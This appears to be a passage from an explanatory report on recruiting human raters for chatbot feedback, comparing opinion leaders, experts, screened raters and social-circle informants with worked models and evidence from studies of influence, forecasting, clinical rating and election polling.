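Suppose a leader and two followers are considering whether a chatbot should joke about religion, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (freely). The leader starts at 1 and both followers start at 0. The leader puts a weight of 0.8 on her own opinion and 0.1 on each follower's. Each follower puts 0.5 on the leader's opinion, 0.5 on their own, and 0 on the other follower's.

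| Round | Leader | Each follower | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Eventually | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The final opinion is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. The share that each person's starting opinion has in it is that person's influence weight, and these weights follow a simple rule:

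a person's influence weight = sum over everyone of (their influence weight × the attention they pay to that person)

Influence therefore comes from having the attention of influential people. If L is the leader's weight and F is each follower's, the rule gives F = 0.1L + 0.5F, so F = 0.2L. The three weights add up to 1, so L = 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and F is about 0.14.

Much of the leader's influence comes from giving her followers' opinions little attention. If she gave all three opinions equal attention while her followers behaved as before, her influence weight would fall to 0.43, and the group would also settle at 0.43.

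Suppose a developer could ask only one of the three for an opinion at the start. The leader would answer 1, which is 0.67 from the group's current average but only 0.29 from its final one. A follower would answer 0, which is 0.33 from the current average and 0.71 from the final one. The leader's answer is therefore a better guide to the group's future opinion than to its current one. By the third round it hardly matters whom the developer asks, because leaders have an advantage only while their opinions are still spreading.

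### When a poll predicts better than the leaders

A developer could also predict where opinion is going by taking a poll and assuming that opinions won't change. In the example, a poll of all three at the start gives 0.33, which is 0.38 away from the final opinion. The leader's opinion is slightly closer.

The comparison is easy to extend to larger groups. Suppose leaders make up a share p of the population and hold a share s of the influence, and their average opinion differs from everyone else's by a gap g. Then

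leaders' error about the final opinion = (1 − s) × g

poll's error about the final opinion = (s − p) × g

The leaders predict better only if s is greater than (1 + p)/2, so they must hold more than half of all the influence, however few they are. Ten people with half the influence over a population of 1,000 would still predict the final opinion slightly worse than a good poll.

The leaders' own opinions would be more useful if they started out close to everyone else's, since the gap g would then be small. Some evidence of this comes from matters of taste. Hahn describes a survey of 1,142 teenagers in which girls who led opinion needed to stay close to what their group already thought, while boys could depart from it much further. Studies of adults also suggest that leaders stay near the centre of the group's opinion and deviate from it slightly. But a developer can't measure the gap without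 also asking a sample of ordinary people, and with that sample it no longer needs the leaders to find out where opinion stands.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, people never change whom they listen to, and they count an argument twice if it reaches them by two routes. If everyone is connected through some chain of listeners, under a mild technical condition the whole group eventually agrees, which real publics rarely do. Communities that ignore each other can settle on different opinions and have different leaders. The model also can't help a developer who wants the full distribution of views, because it predicts that disagreement will disappear.

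### When a crowd with leaders gets the facts right

The same model can describe people trying to work out a fact, such as how many jobs a technology will create. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, suppose that everyone starts with an independent guess that is right on average but contains some error. They call a society wise if its members' shared final opinion approaches the truth as the society grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence weight of the most influential person shrinks towards zero.

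Uneven influence is a problem for the same reason as uneven workloads in a rater pool. If everyone's guess is equally noisy, we can calculate how many independent guesses the final opinion is worth by using the formula for the effective number of raters, with influence weights in place of shares of the labels. For the group of three, the answer is about 1.8. In a society of a million where one person has an influence weight of 10% and the rest share the other 90% equally, it is about 100. Most of the information held by the other 999,999 people makes no difference to the outcome.

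Golub and Jackson show that a small group can have the same effect as one dominant person if everyone pays the group some attention, directly or through others, and this attention doesn't shrink as the society grows. If everyone in a country, including the commentators themselves, gave at least 10% of their attention to the same ten commentators, the final opinion could never be more precise than an average of 1,000 independent guesses. A sample of 1,000 is still respectable, so the theorem is less alarming for a real country than it sounds, though it is more worrying if all ten commentators have read the same mistaken report.

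*Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) found that people's habits can matter as much as the network. Giving extra weight to people who are already popular can make a wise society unwise, and discounting popularity can make an unwise one wise. Golub and Jackson also found that how fast a society reaches agreement does not indicate whether it is wise. The group of three nearly agreed after three rounds, but the view they approached came mostly from what one person had thought at the start.

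This creates a trade-off in using leaders as raters. Their starting opinions best predict the group's final opinion when they hold most of the influence, but then the final opinion is a poor guide to the facts. If influence is spread widely enough for the crowd to be accurate, no small set of leaders can predict the final opinion much better than anyone else.

### A hundred influential people in AI and the American public

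In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the public with people prominent in AI. For the prominent group, they used *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in the field, which included 43 chief executives and founders as well as researchers, artists and political advisers. About 11% were billionaires. For the public, they recruited 330 people in the United States through Prolific, matched to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

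The researchers read *Time*'s interviews with the people on the list, marked the hopes and fears they expressed about AI, and chose 20 of each. Each member of the public saw ten random pairs of these and picked the one in each pair that they would want money spent on. The votes produced a ranking of all 40. The researchers then scored each group on the list by how high the public ranked the things that group had talked about:

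misalignment = sum of (mentions × public's rank) / total mentions

Rank runs from 0 for the public's top priority to 1 for its lowest. A group that mentioned the top priority three times and the lowest once would score 0.25. Random choices would produce a score of 0.5.

People under 38 were closest to the public, followed by academics and people who were not billionaires. White people and those who worked outside Silicon Valley also came relatively close. Older people on the list were furthest away, and billionaires and people who worked in Silicon Valley were also far from the public. The public ranked human rights first, scientific breakthroughs second, human oversight of AI third, and the fear that strict regulation would slow AI down last.

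The researchers also compared each group on the list with the same group in the public. Young influencers matched young members of the public best. But women and people of colour on the list often had very different views from women and people of colour in the public. Moreira and colleagues suggest that people from these groups may have to conform to the industry's culture to rise in it. Whatever the reason, a developer could use a quota to fill half the seats on a panel of AI leaders with women and still learn little about what most women think.

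As Moreira and colleagues acknowledge, they collected the two sides' views in different ways, which seriously weakens the comparison. The public voted on a fixed set of statements, while the people on the list spoke to journalists, who tailored the questions to each person's work. Someone listed for studying bias in hiring will probably talk about bias in hiring, even if she would also put human rights first in a vote. The public ranked the removal of bias from AI hiring 30th out of 40 and the participation of under-represented communities 31st. If women and people of colour on the list were more likely to work on such subjects, their interviews would make them look further from the public than they are.

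The voting had its own limits. The public could rank only statements that someone on the list had made, although participants had expressed 86 distinct fears and 75 distinct hopes in their own words. Everyone in the final analysis had also read the views of at least five influencers before voting, which may have moved some participants' views closer to those on the list. The study also compared an international list with an American public. It is good evidence that prominence in AI doesn't make a person typical, but the order of the groups is less certain.

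It also concerns a different kind of leader from Lazarsfeld's. *Time*'s editors and reporters chose people for their achievements and their effect on the field, and nobody measured whether the 330 participants had taken any opinions from them. A friend who follows AI news may influence a participant's opinions much more, and may hold views much closer to the participant's own.

### When leaders could serve as raters

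None of the researchers in this section, including Moreira and colleagues, trained a model on opinion leaders' feedback. The case for using leaders as raters therefore rests on simulations, mathematics and trials of how news spreads, and it is fairly narrow.

Using opinion leaders as raters would make sense only if a developer wants to know how public opinion will change, for example because it expects to use the same training data for several years. The developer would also need evidence that a small group holds most of the influence on the particular question in the community that will use the model. It would need to choose leaders by their measured effect on others rather than by fame or self-description, and to include leaders from every community that forms its opinions independently. If it wants to know what the public thinks today, a random or well-matched sample is better.

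Even when these conditions hold, leaders can supply only evidence about opinion and have no authority to decide for their followers. People may take a friend's advice on films without wanting that friend to choose a chatbot's rules. Leaders with a formal following, such as the religious leaders who have advised Anthropic, don't gain that authority just because people listen to them.

A model trained on leaders' views could also make its own prediction come true. Suppose the two followers in the earlier example start using a chatbot that repeats the leader's current opinion, and each moves 0.2 of their attention from their own opinion to the chatbot. The leader's influence weight then rises from 0.71 to 0.78. The developer would later find that opinion had moved towards the leader's, as expected, but could not easily tell how much of the movement the chatbot had caused.

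One way to test leaders as raters is to train two models, one on leaders' feedback and one on feedback from a random sample of the same community. People outside both groups, who had used neither model, would compare the two straight away and again a year later. If leaders anticipate where opinion is going, the model trained on their feedback should do better in the second comparison than in the first.

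Katz describes a way to recruit both groups at once that he believes nobody has tried. Researchers would draw a representative sample and map each person's contacts. A developer could ask 100 randomly chosen people for ratings and for the names of people they talk to about the subject, then ask those people for ratings too. The first set of ratings would show current opinion, and the second would show which way these conversations might be shifting it.

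## Experts as raters

Opinion leaders have influence, but they may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a reply is correct. For that task, a developer could use expert raters, chosen for their knowledge of a subject or their record of judging it accurately. The case for experts is clearest when an answer can be checked against something other than opinion. For example, a laboratory can measure the calories in a curry, but no similar test can settle a question of value, such as whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying.

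Many of the questions that developers ask experts mix fact and value. For example, whether a reply is safe for a suicidal user depends partly on what the user would do after reading it, a fact that usually nobody can observe. It also depends on a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a warmer conversation.

### Accuracy and shared mistakes

Averaging several people's estimates helps because some guess too high and others too low. Jack Soll, who studies group judgement at Duke University, asks his students to estimate the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle, which is $69. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, one student typically misses by $45, the average of two students by $35 and the average of three by $30, while the average of the whole class missed by $1.

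How well this works depends on how accurate each person is and how often people make the same mistake. If everyone is equally accurate and nobody leans consistently high or low, then

typical error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Here s is one person's typical error, n is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

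Suppose a chatbot states how many calories are in a portion of curry, and the developer asks five dietitians and fifty other people to estimate the true number. Suppose also that each dietitian is typically wrong by 100 calories, and each of the others by 400.

| Correlation between errors | Error of the five dietitians' average | Error of the fifty others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 calories | 57 calories |
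| 0.1 | 53 calories | 137 calories |
| 0.5 | 77 calories | 286 calories |

If everyone errs independently, the dietitians do better. But if the dietitians all learned from the same textbook and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the other fifty still err independently, the crowd does better. Its average is off by 57 calories and the dietitians' by 77, even though each member of the crowd has a typical error four times as large as a dietitian's. Adding more dietitians would hardly help, because the average of even an unlimited number of them would be off by 71.

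However, the dietitians are ahead again if most of the fifty forget about the cooking oil and this raises the correlation between their errors to just 0.02. If the crowd's errors are independent, the developer should use both groups. The midpoint of the two groups' averages has a typical error of 48 calories, provided the crowd's errors are unrelated to the dietitians'.

These results use squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), which also allows for correlated judgements, notes that another measure, such as average absolute error, can change the conclusions.

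### Choosing judges by their record

To use the best judges, a developer has to know who they are. The *Wall Street Journal* surveys about 50 economists every six months. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that the most accurate economist in late 2005 ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year. The paper proposes averaging the judgments of the few people with the best records instead of relying on the single best person or on everybody.

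They tested this on 40 sets of estimates from laboratory experiments, in which nearly 1,400 people guessed quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 professional forecasts of six American economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. For each new question, they ranked people by the accuracy of their earlier answers and averaged the estimates of the top few. The table shows the resulting error as a share of the average person's error.

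| Whose estimate | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The person with the best record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Everyone's average | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of a top group | 0.56 (seven people) | 0.75 (six people) |

Most of the improvement came from averaging itself. Choosing the right people reduced the remaining error by 11% in the laboratory data and 5% in the forecasts. When the researchers ranked the laboratory participants by their performance on only the previous question, no small group beat the whole crowd.

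The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), used simulations and 90 datasets. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, report that groups of about 5 to 13 people performed best in that study, and that Mannes and colleagues recommend the top five as a rule of thumb. A small group has an advantage over the whole crowd when people differ a good deal in accuracy, their records predict how they will do next, and the group's members err in different directions. If the records are uninformative, the loss is modest, because five people already provide much of the benefit of averaging.

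Olsson and Loveday found that the individually best forecasters don't necessarily make the best group. Choosing people by their accuracy over the past year reduced squared error by an average of 16% compared with the whole panel. Another method reduced it by 26%. This method started with everyone and repeatedly removed the forecaster whose departure most improved the group's average forecast, until about ten remained. It can keep a mediocre forecaster whose errors offset the others' and drop a good one who makes the same errors as the rest. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* similarly scored 1,233 people by what each contributed to the crowd's accuracy, which worked better than weighting them by their own accuracy.

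A developer can build such records by mixing questions with known answers into raters' ordinary work. It may also be possible to score raters without known answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) scored forecasters by comparing their predictions with one another's, and usually got the best results from the top-scoring 5% to 20%. Such a method could fail badly if most of the crowd shared a misconception. All this research concerns forecasts and numerical estimates, so its advice on group size may not apply exactly to judgements of a chatbot's replies.

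### Screening raters by agreement

Developers often choose raters by how closely they agree with the researchers, which measures accuracy only if the researchers are right. DeepMind did this for GopherCite, an early model that supported its answers with quotations from web pages. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, recruited people in the United Kingdom who spoke English as their first language and had a university degree. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already judged. To pass, they had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which answer was better. Only 24 passed, but three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human judgements for training.

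DeepMind also gave participants four easy examples to check that they were paying attention and understood the task, and about 85% passed. The agreement test was much harder to pass, so it probably removed many people who were attentive and understood the task. Luck also affected who passed, because the test was short. Someone who agrees with the researchers on 80% of pairs in the long run has only a 41% chance of agreeing on at least 17 out of 20.

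Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, support carefully selecting a small number of raters. They suggest choosing people with strong language skills and discarding the data of anyone whose ratings differ too much from those of experts. But they point out that researchers don't always agree. In two earlier studies of text summaries, researchers agreed with one another 60% and 73% of the time. Someone with a 73% agreement rate would have about a 17% chance of reaching DeepMind's threshold on 20 pairs. The tasks were different, but a developer should probably check whether its own researchers could pass a test before using it on others. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend that experts reach a set level of agreement before anyone treats their ratings as a standard.

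A screening test can make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose a test has 20 pairs of answers. In 15 of them, one answer is plainly wrong, and every rater agrees with the researchers 95% of the time. In the other five, the answers differ only in length, and the researchers always prefer the short one. Of 100 raters, 70 choose the short answer 90% of the time, and 30 like detail and choose the short answer only 20% of the time. If raters must agree with the researchers on at least 17 pairs to pass, about 68 of the 70 will pass, but only about 4 of the 30.

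| On new pairs that differ only in length | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two raters agree | 57% | 76% |
| Share of votes for the short answer | 69% | 86% |

The screened data look better because the raters agree more often. But the raters who failed the test were just as good at spotting wrong answers, and the test's only effect was to remove most of the people who like detail. The developer could avoid this by scoring raters only on the 15 pairs with a plainly wrong answer.

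DeepMind's test included both kinds of question. Whether a quotation supports a claim is close to checkable, but choosing the better answer was partly a matter of taste, since the instructions favoured shorter evidence and more natural English. Such instructions are reasonable if the raters' job is to apply the researchers' standard, which Coyne calls extension, but not if it is to show what users prefer.

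### How far experts agree about model outputs

Choosing raters who agree with experts is also harder to justify if the experts disagree with one another. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health questions, doctors read a model's reply and decide whether it meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 doctors and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

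The doctors said a criterion was met 77% of the time, so two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Typically, two doctors judged each case. If two judged every case, their actual rate of disagreement would correspond to a kappa score of about 0.36, which is better than chance (0) but far from perfect agreement (1).

Unusually strict or lenient doctors contributed little to the disagreement. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation was specific to particular cases or due to doctors' own inconsistency. Screening out dissenters would therefore probably not have helped much. Clearer questions with more context might help a little, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained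 only about 3% of the variation. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation had either of these flaws, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain.

*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of doctors, 135 in total, on 82,500 decisions. The hard cases were often replies that sounded plausible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

Agreement also varies with what experts judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors agreed fairly well on whether models' answers were correct, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 on the same scale. Two clinicians in *MedKIT* (2026) scored 100 replies, and their scores had a correlation of 0.76 for structured answers and 0.62 for open-ended recommendations.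 Two experts who rated emotional support in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 on how well replies soothed the user, but only 0.40 on endorsement. The lower figure is very uncertain because they rated just 60 replies.

### Two studies of replies to people at risk

Studies of mental health in 2026 found both good and very poor agreement among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, using five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest reflected disagreement and error. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

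The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning whether a reply was clear about an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that another gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 into a 3 would represent neither view.

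Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists hold different but coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings erases those philosophies. The boundaries example is convincing, because the psychiatrists described different rules that fit their scores. But with only three raters, it is hard to tell a philosophy from a personal habit of scoring high or low. The study also can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

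Clinicians agreed far more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Three of the study's six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with users at varying levels of suicide risk. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in about 75% of cases.

The main reason is probably the scoring guide. The clinicians rated 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about safety, rather than general qualities. They also trained together and received feedback during the study, and all six worked for Spring Health, the company that ran it. The guide also settled the question that had divided the psychiatrists, by classing a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm.

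The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that trained clinicians can apply Spring Health's guide consistently, but not that other clinicians would accept it, although Spring Health did ask outside experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts to comment on it. A detailed guide is a good way for a developer to get consistent ratings from a few experts, but it leaves the contested choices to the people who write the guide.

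### Gaps between experts and the public

Experts who agree with one another on questions of value may still disagree with the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of AI experts in the United States with those of 5,410 American adults, whom the Pew Research Center had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses.

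| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

The first row is partly a forecast, so the experts may turn out to be right. The other two rows describe how people feel, and knowing more about AI doesn't make someone's feelings a better guide to the public's. People who like AI are also more likely to choose a career in it, so some of the gap may have existed before the experts gained their expertise.

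But AI experts and the American public both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would regulate it too little. A panel of experts might therefore stand in for the public on whether to regulate AI more, but it would badly misjudge how enthusiastic about AI the public wants a chatbot to be.

In a more direct survey of values, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) asked 743 people from a representative American sample, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners how important they considered values such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI systems. The practitioners rated these values as less important than the representative sample did, and emphasised different ones. The earlier comparison of influential people in AI with the American public suggested a similar difference, but it is less reliable.

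These surveys show that AI experts are a poor substitute for the public on some questions of value, but not which group is right. A developer might still prefer the experts' answers if experts are better at judging such questions.

### Whether some people judge moral questions better

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have an advantage because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can spend their working lives on moral problems. On assisted dying, for example, most people might not have considered whether giving a patient a lethal drug differs morally from withdrawing treatment. Someone who has studied the subject knows the main arguments on both sides and the weaknesses of each.

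The usual objection is that people can't agree on who the moral experts are. Michael Cholbi, another philosopher, called this the credentials problem in 2007. A developer can test dietitians on a meal whose calories a laboratory has measured, but there is no similar test for moral judgement. Somebody who picks a moral expert for giving sensible answers has to decide which answers are sensible, and so is screening by agreement. Academic qualifications don't solve the problem, because professional philosophers disagree about the main theories of ethics, and a developer could get almost any answer to a contested question by choosing which philosopher to ask.

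One reply is that a developer can test for some signs of good judgement without knowing the right answers. These include knowing the relevant facts, treating similar cases alike and ignoring irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran one such test in 2012, giving moral dilemmas to philosophers and other people in different orders. The order should make no difference, but it swayed the philosophers about as much as everyone else. This is evidence against relying on a philosophy degree to choose raters, but a developer could still use the test itself, whatever the candidates' qualifications. It would mainly rule out bad judges, since a person can apply a terrible principle consistently.

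Defenders of moral expertise can also point out that the public has the same credentials problem, since no answer key shows that the majority is right about assisted dying. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to consult the public because they think it judges better than experts. But it doesn't affect the argument that people have a right to a say, however well they judge.

A developer could avoid much of the dispute by having ethicists only explain the arguments to a panel of ordinary people, who would then make the decision. The philosophers and theologians whom Anthropic has consulted about Claude could be useful in this role even if their own judgments are no better than anyone else's. The panel could vote before and after the explanations to show how much the arguments changed people's minds. Somebody would still have to choose the ethicists, and a one-sided selection could sway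 the panel. To reduce this risk, the developer could let people on each side of the question nominate the speaker who makes their case.

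## Raters who report what other people think

Experts, opinion leaders and ordinary panel members all give their own judgement. A developer can instead use a rater as an informant, by asking how other people would answer. A pupil at the school might dislike the curry herself but report that 15 of the 20 classmates she knows well would choose it. From her report, the cooks might learn about the preferences of 20 pupils instead of only hers.

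Researchers have mostly tested this idea on elections, because they can later check the answers against the votes. A social-circle question asks what share of a person's contacts will vote for each candidate, and an expectation question asks who will win. A chatbot developer could ask raters how many of the people they know would find a reply offensive, or whether most people would.

### Ten raters who each know twenty people

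Suppose the public is evenly split on whether a chatbot should joke about religion, and a developer draws ten raters at random. If the raters give their own opinions, the standard error is 16 percentage points. If each rater instead reports accurately on 20 acquaintances, and the 200 acquaintances are all different people and no more alike than strangers, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, the same as for a poll of 200 people.

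Real acquaintances provide less information because friends tend to agree. Let ρ again be a correlation, this time between the opinions of two people in the same circle. A circle of m people is then worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With ρ at 0.1, 20 acquaintances are worth about seven. Even an enormous circle is never worth more than 1/ρ people.

Circles can also overlap. If the raters all work in one office, each might include the same ten colleagues among the 20 people they report on. The raters then cover only 110 people and count ten of them ten times each.

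| What the ten raters report | Worth this many independent people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Their own opinions | 10 | 16 points |
| 200 different people, ρ = 0 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 different people, ρ = 0.1 | 69 | 6 points |
| 200 different people, ρ = 0.27 | 33 | 9 points |
| 10 shared colleagues and 100 other people, ρ = 0 | 36 | 8 points |
| The same 20 people for every rater, ρ = 0 | 20 | 11 points |

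The value of 0.27 is a rough estimate for American politics. In *Network topology effects on the social circle polls*, Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues (2025) used two surveys from the week before the 2016 presidential election to estimate that about 24% of an average voter's contacts preferred the other candidate. In an evenly divided public, ρ is then (1 − 2 × 0.24)², or 0.27. Even with circles this one-sided, ten raters would be worth about 33 if they knew what their acquaintances think.

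### Evidence from elections

Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared expectations with intentions in American surveys that had asked the same people who they thought would win and who they intended to vote for, usually about a month before a presidential election. The data covered 345 state races between 1952 and 2008, with an average of only 38 respondents each. The candidate most respondents expected to win the state did so in 81% of races, while the candidate most intended to vote for won in 69%. Vote-share forecasts based on expectations were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those based on intentions.

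They calculate that each voter's expectation was as informative as a random poll of 11 people. They equate this to polling 20 friends, after allowing for friends voting alike, but that figure is doubtful. They estimate that slightly less than half of the variation in votes is common to a social circle. According to the formula above, polling any number of friends that similar would be little more informative than polling two independent people. So voters probably knew something besides how their friends would vote, such as how their friends differed from the rest of the state.

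Expectations also worked with badly skewed samples. Forecasts based only on what Republican voters expected, with about 19 people per race, missed by 4.8 points, while forecasts based on the full sample's voting intentions missed by 5.4. Democrats' expectations also beat the full sample's intentions. But Rothschild and Wolfers had corrected for each party's usual optimism, which they estimated from the results of the same elections. A developer has no comparable record of how far raters misjudge the public's reactions to a chatbot.

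Social-circle questions give a share for each option, so they can also estimate the spread of views. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) found that these questions predicted vote shares in the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections better than questions about people's own voting intentions did. Complexity Science Hub's *Why traditional polls were wrong about Trump and may be wrong again* reports that they improved predictions in eight elections up to 2024. In a 2024 survey of 990 Austrians, the average error per party was 1.9 for the social-circle question and 3 for the question about own intentions. But in 2020, as Galesic acknowledged, questions about other people's votes wrongly suggested a narrow Electoral College win for Donald Trump, although the survey had too few people in each state for good state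 forecasts.

The gain can also be small. Palermo and colleagues reanalysed the two 2016 surveys, counting only supporters of the two main candidates. Hillary Clinton won the popular vote by 2.2 points. In one survey, respondents' own intentions put her 7.9 points ahead, and their reports about their social circles put her 8.9 points ahead. In the other, own intentions put Trump ahead by 4.2 points and social circles by 4.0. The social-circle question reduced sampling error about as much as doubling the number of respondents, or slightly less, but it barely changed either estimate. If a survey's respondents are unrepresentative, the social circles they describe probably are too. Palermo and colleagues devised a formula that combines both questions to correct for one-sided circles. It was more accurate than ordinary polling in their simulations, but in both real surveys its estimate was further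 from the result than that of either question alone.

### When well-connected raters help

A rater who knows 50 people can report on more opinions than one who knows five, so a developer might look for sociable raters. It can find them easily without mapping a network because, on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. This is called the friendship paradox, and it arises because popular people appear on more lists of friends than unpopular people do. In a club where one member knows the other four and they know only that member, the average person has 1.6 friends. Four of the members have a friend with four friends, and the popular member's friends have one each, so the average friend has 3.4.

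Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *What Do Your Friends Think?*, used this to design polls. One of their methods picks people at random and asks each for a randomly chosen friend's estimate, based on that friend's own circle. If opinions are unrelated to how many friends people have, then

variance of the average report = p(1 − p) / n × average of (1 / number of friends)

where p is the share of people who hold the opinion and n is the number of reporters. Reporters with more friends therefore make the estimate more precise.

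The method is biased when people with one opinion have more friends than everyone else, because they appear in more circles. Suppose 30% of the public likes chatty replies and each of these people has 40 friends, while everyone else has 20. The average person has 26 friends, and people who like chatty replies account for 12/26, or 46%, of all the friends that reporters could name. If reporters are drawn in proportion to their number of friends, their reports will average 46% instead of 30%, and asking more reporters will not correct the error.

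Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy tested their methods on five real networks, including Facebook friends and physicists who had written papers together. Asking a random friend about their circle gave a smaller error than asking randomly chosen people about theirs, or asking people for their own opinions. This held at every sample size they tried, up to about 1% of the network, even when opinion was slightly correlated with number of friends. But a computer assigned the opinions, and every simulated reporter knew exactly what their friends thought.

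Some evidence also comes from real forecasts. *Social Networks and Citizen Election Forecasting* found that a single short measure of the size of a person's network improved predictions, while the expertise of the people in it had no predictive power.

### False consensus and hidden opinions

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call false consensus. In Rothschild and Wolfers's data, 71% of voters expected their own candidate to win the state. Among those intending to vote Democrat, 69% expected the Democrat to win, compared with 27% of those intending to vote Republican.

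It is partly reasonable for voters to expect their own candidate to win, because a voter who knows only her own vote and those of a few similar friends has evidence that her candidate is popular. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that such reasoning explains about half of the gap in expectations between the two parties' supporters, so wishful thinking may explain some of the rest.

Even if raters reported their contacts' views accurately, the reports would carry over some of the rater pool's bias. Suppose 80% of a crowdwork platform's raters want a chatbot to joke about religion, while the public is evenly split. If 24% of each rater's contacts disagree with the rater, the reports will average 66% in favour. This is closer to the public's 50% than the raters' own 80% is, but recruiting more people from the same platform would not bring it closer.

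Raters can also mistake what people say for what they think. Asking about friends has one advantage here, since people who are embarrassed to admit an unpopular choice may be less embarrassed to attribute it to their friends, as Galesic told the Santa Fe Institute. But a rater can't report an opinion that friends keep to themselves. If 8 of a rater's 20 acquaintances enjoy crude jokes and 4 of those 8 hide it, the rater will count only 4. When people everywhere hide the same opinion, all the raters will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the result look reliable. This matters for chatbots because people often use them alone, where they may want replies that they wouldn't defend in front of friends.

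### Predicting what another group finds offensive

Some researchers have asked raters to predict the reactions of a group they don't belong to, a method called vicarious annotation. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023), the largest test covered here, used 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. About 750 crowdworkers, divided fairly evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, said whether comments offended them and predicted how offensive the other two groups would find the same comments. The design called for at least six people from each group to judge each comment.

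The table gives kappa scores for how well each group's majority prediction matched the other group's actual majority on comments about general politics. The last column shows how well the predictors' own reactions matched that same majority.

| Predictors | Group they predicted | Kappa for their predictions | Kappa for their own reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
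| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Asking people to predict another group's reactions was therefore hardly better than using their own reactions, and in two cases it was slightly worse. On comments about abortion, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well with each other about what would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57. But their predictions matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance, with kappas of −0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for independents. A developer who checked only whether the predictors agreed with each other would have trusted these predictions.

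On comments about guns, almost nobody's predictions matched the majority views they were checked against. This may be due as much to the standard as to the predictors, because the majority view of six or so people is an unreliable guide to what a whole party finds offensive. The task was also harder than a social-circle question. Raters had to imagine millions of strangers, many of whom they may have known mainly from the news, instead of counting people they knew.

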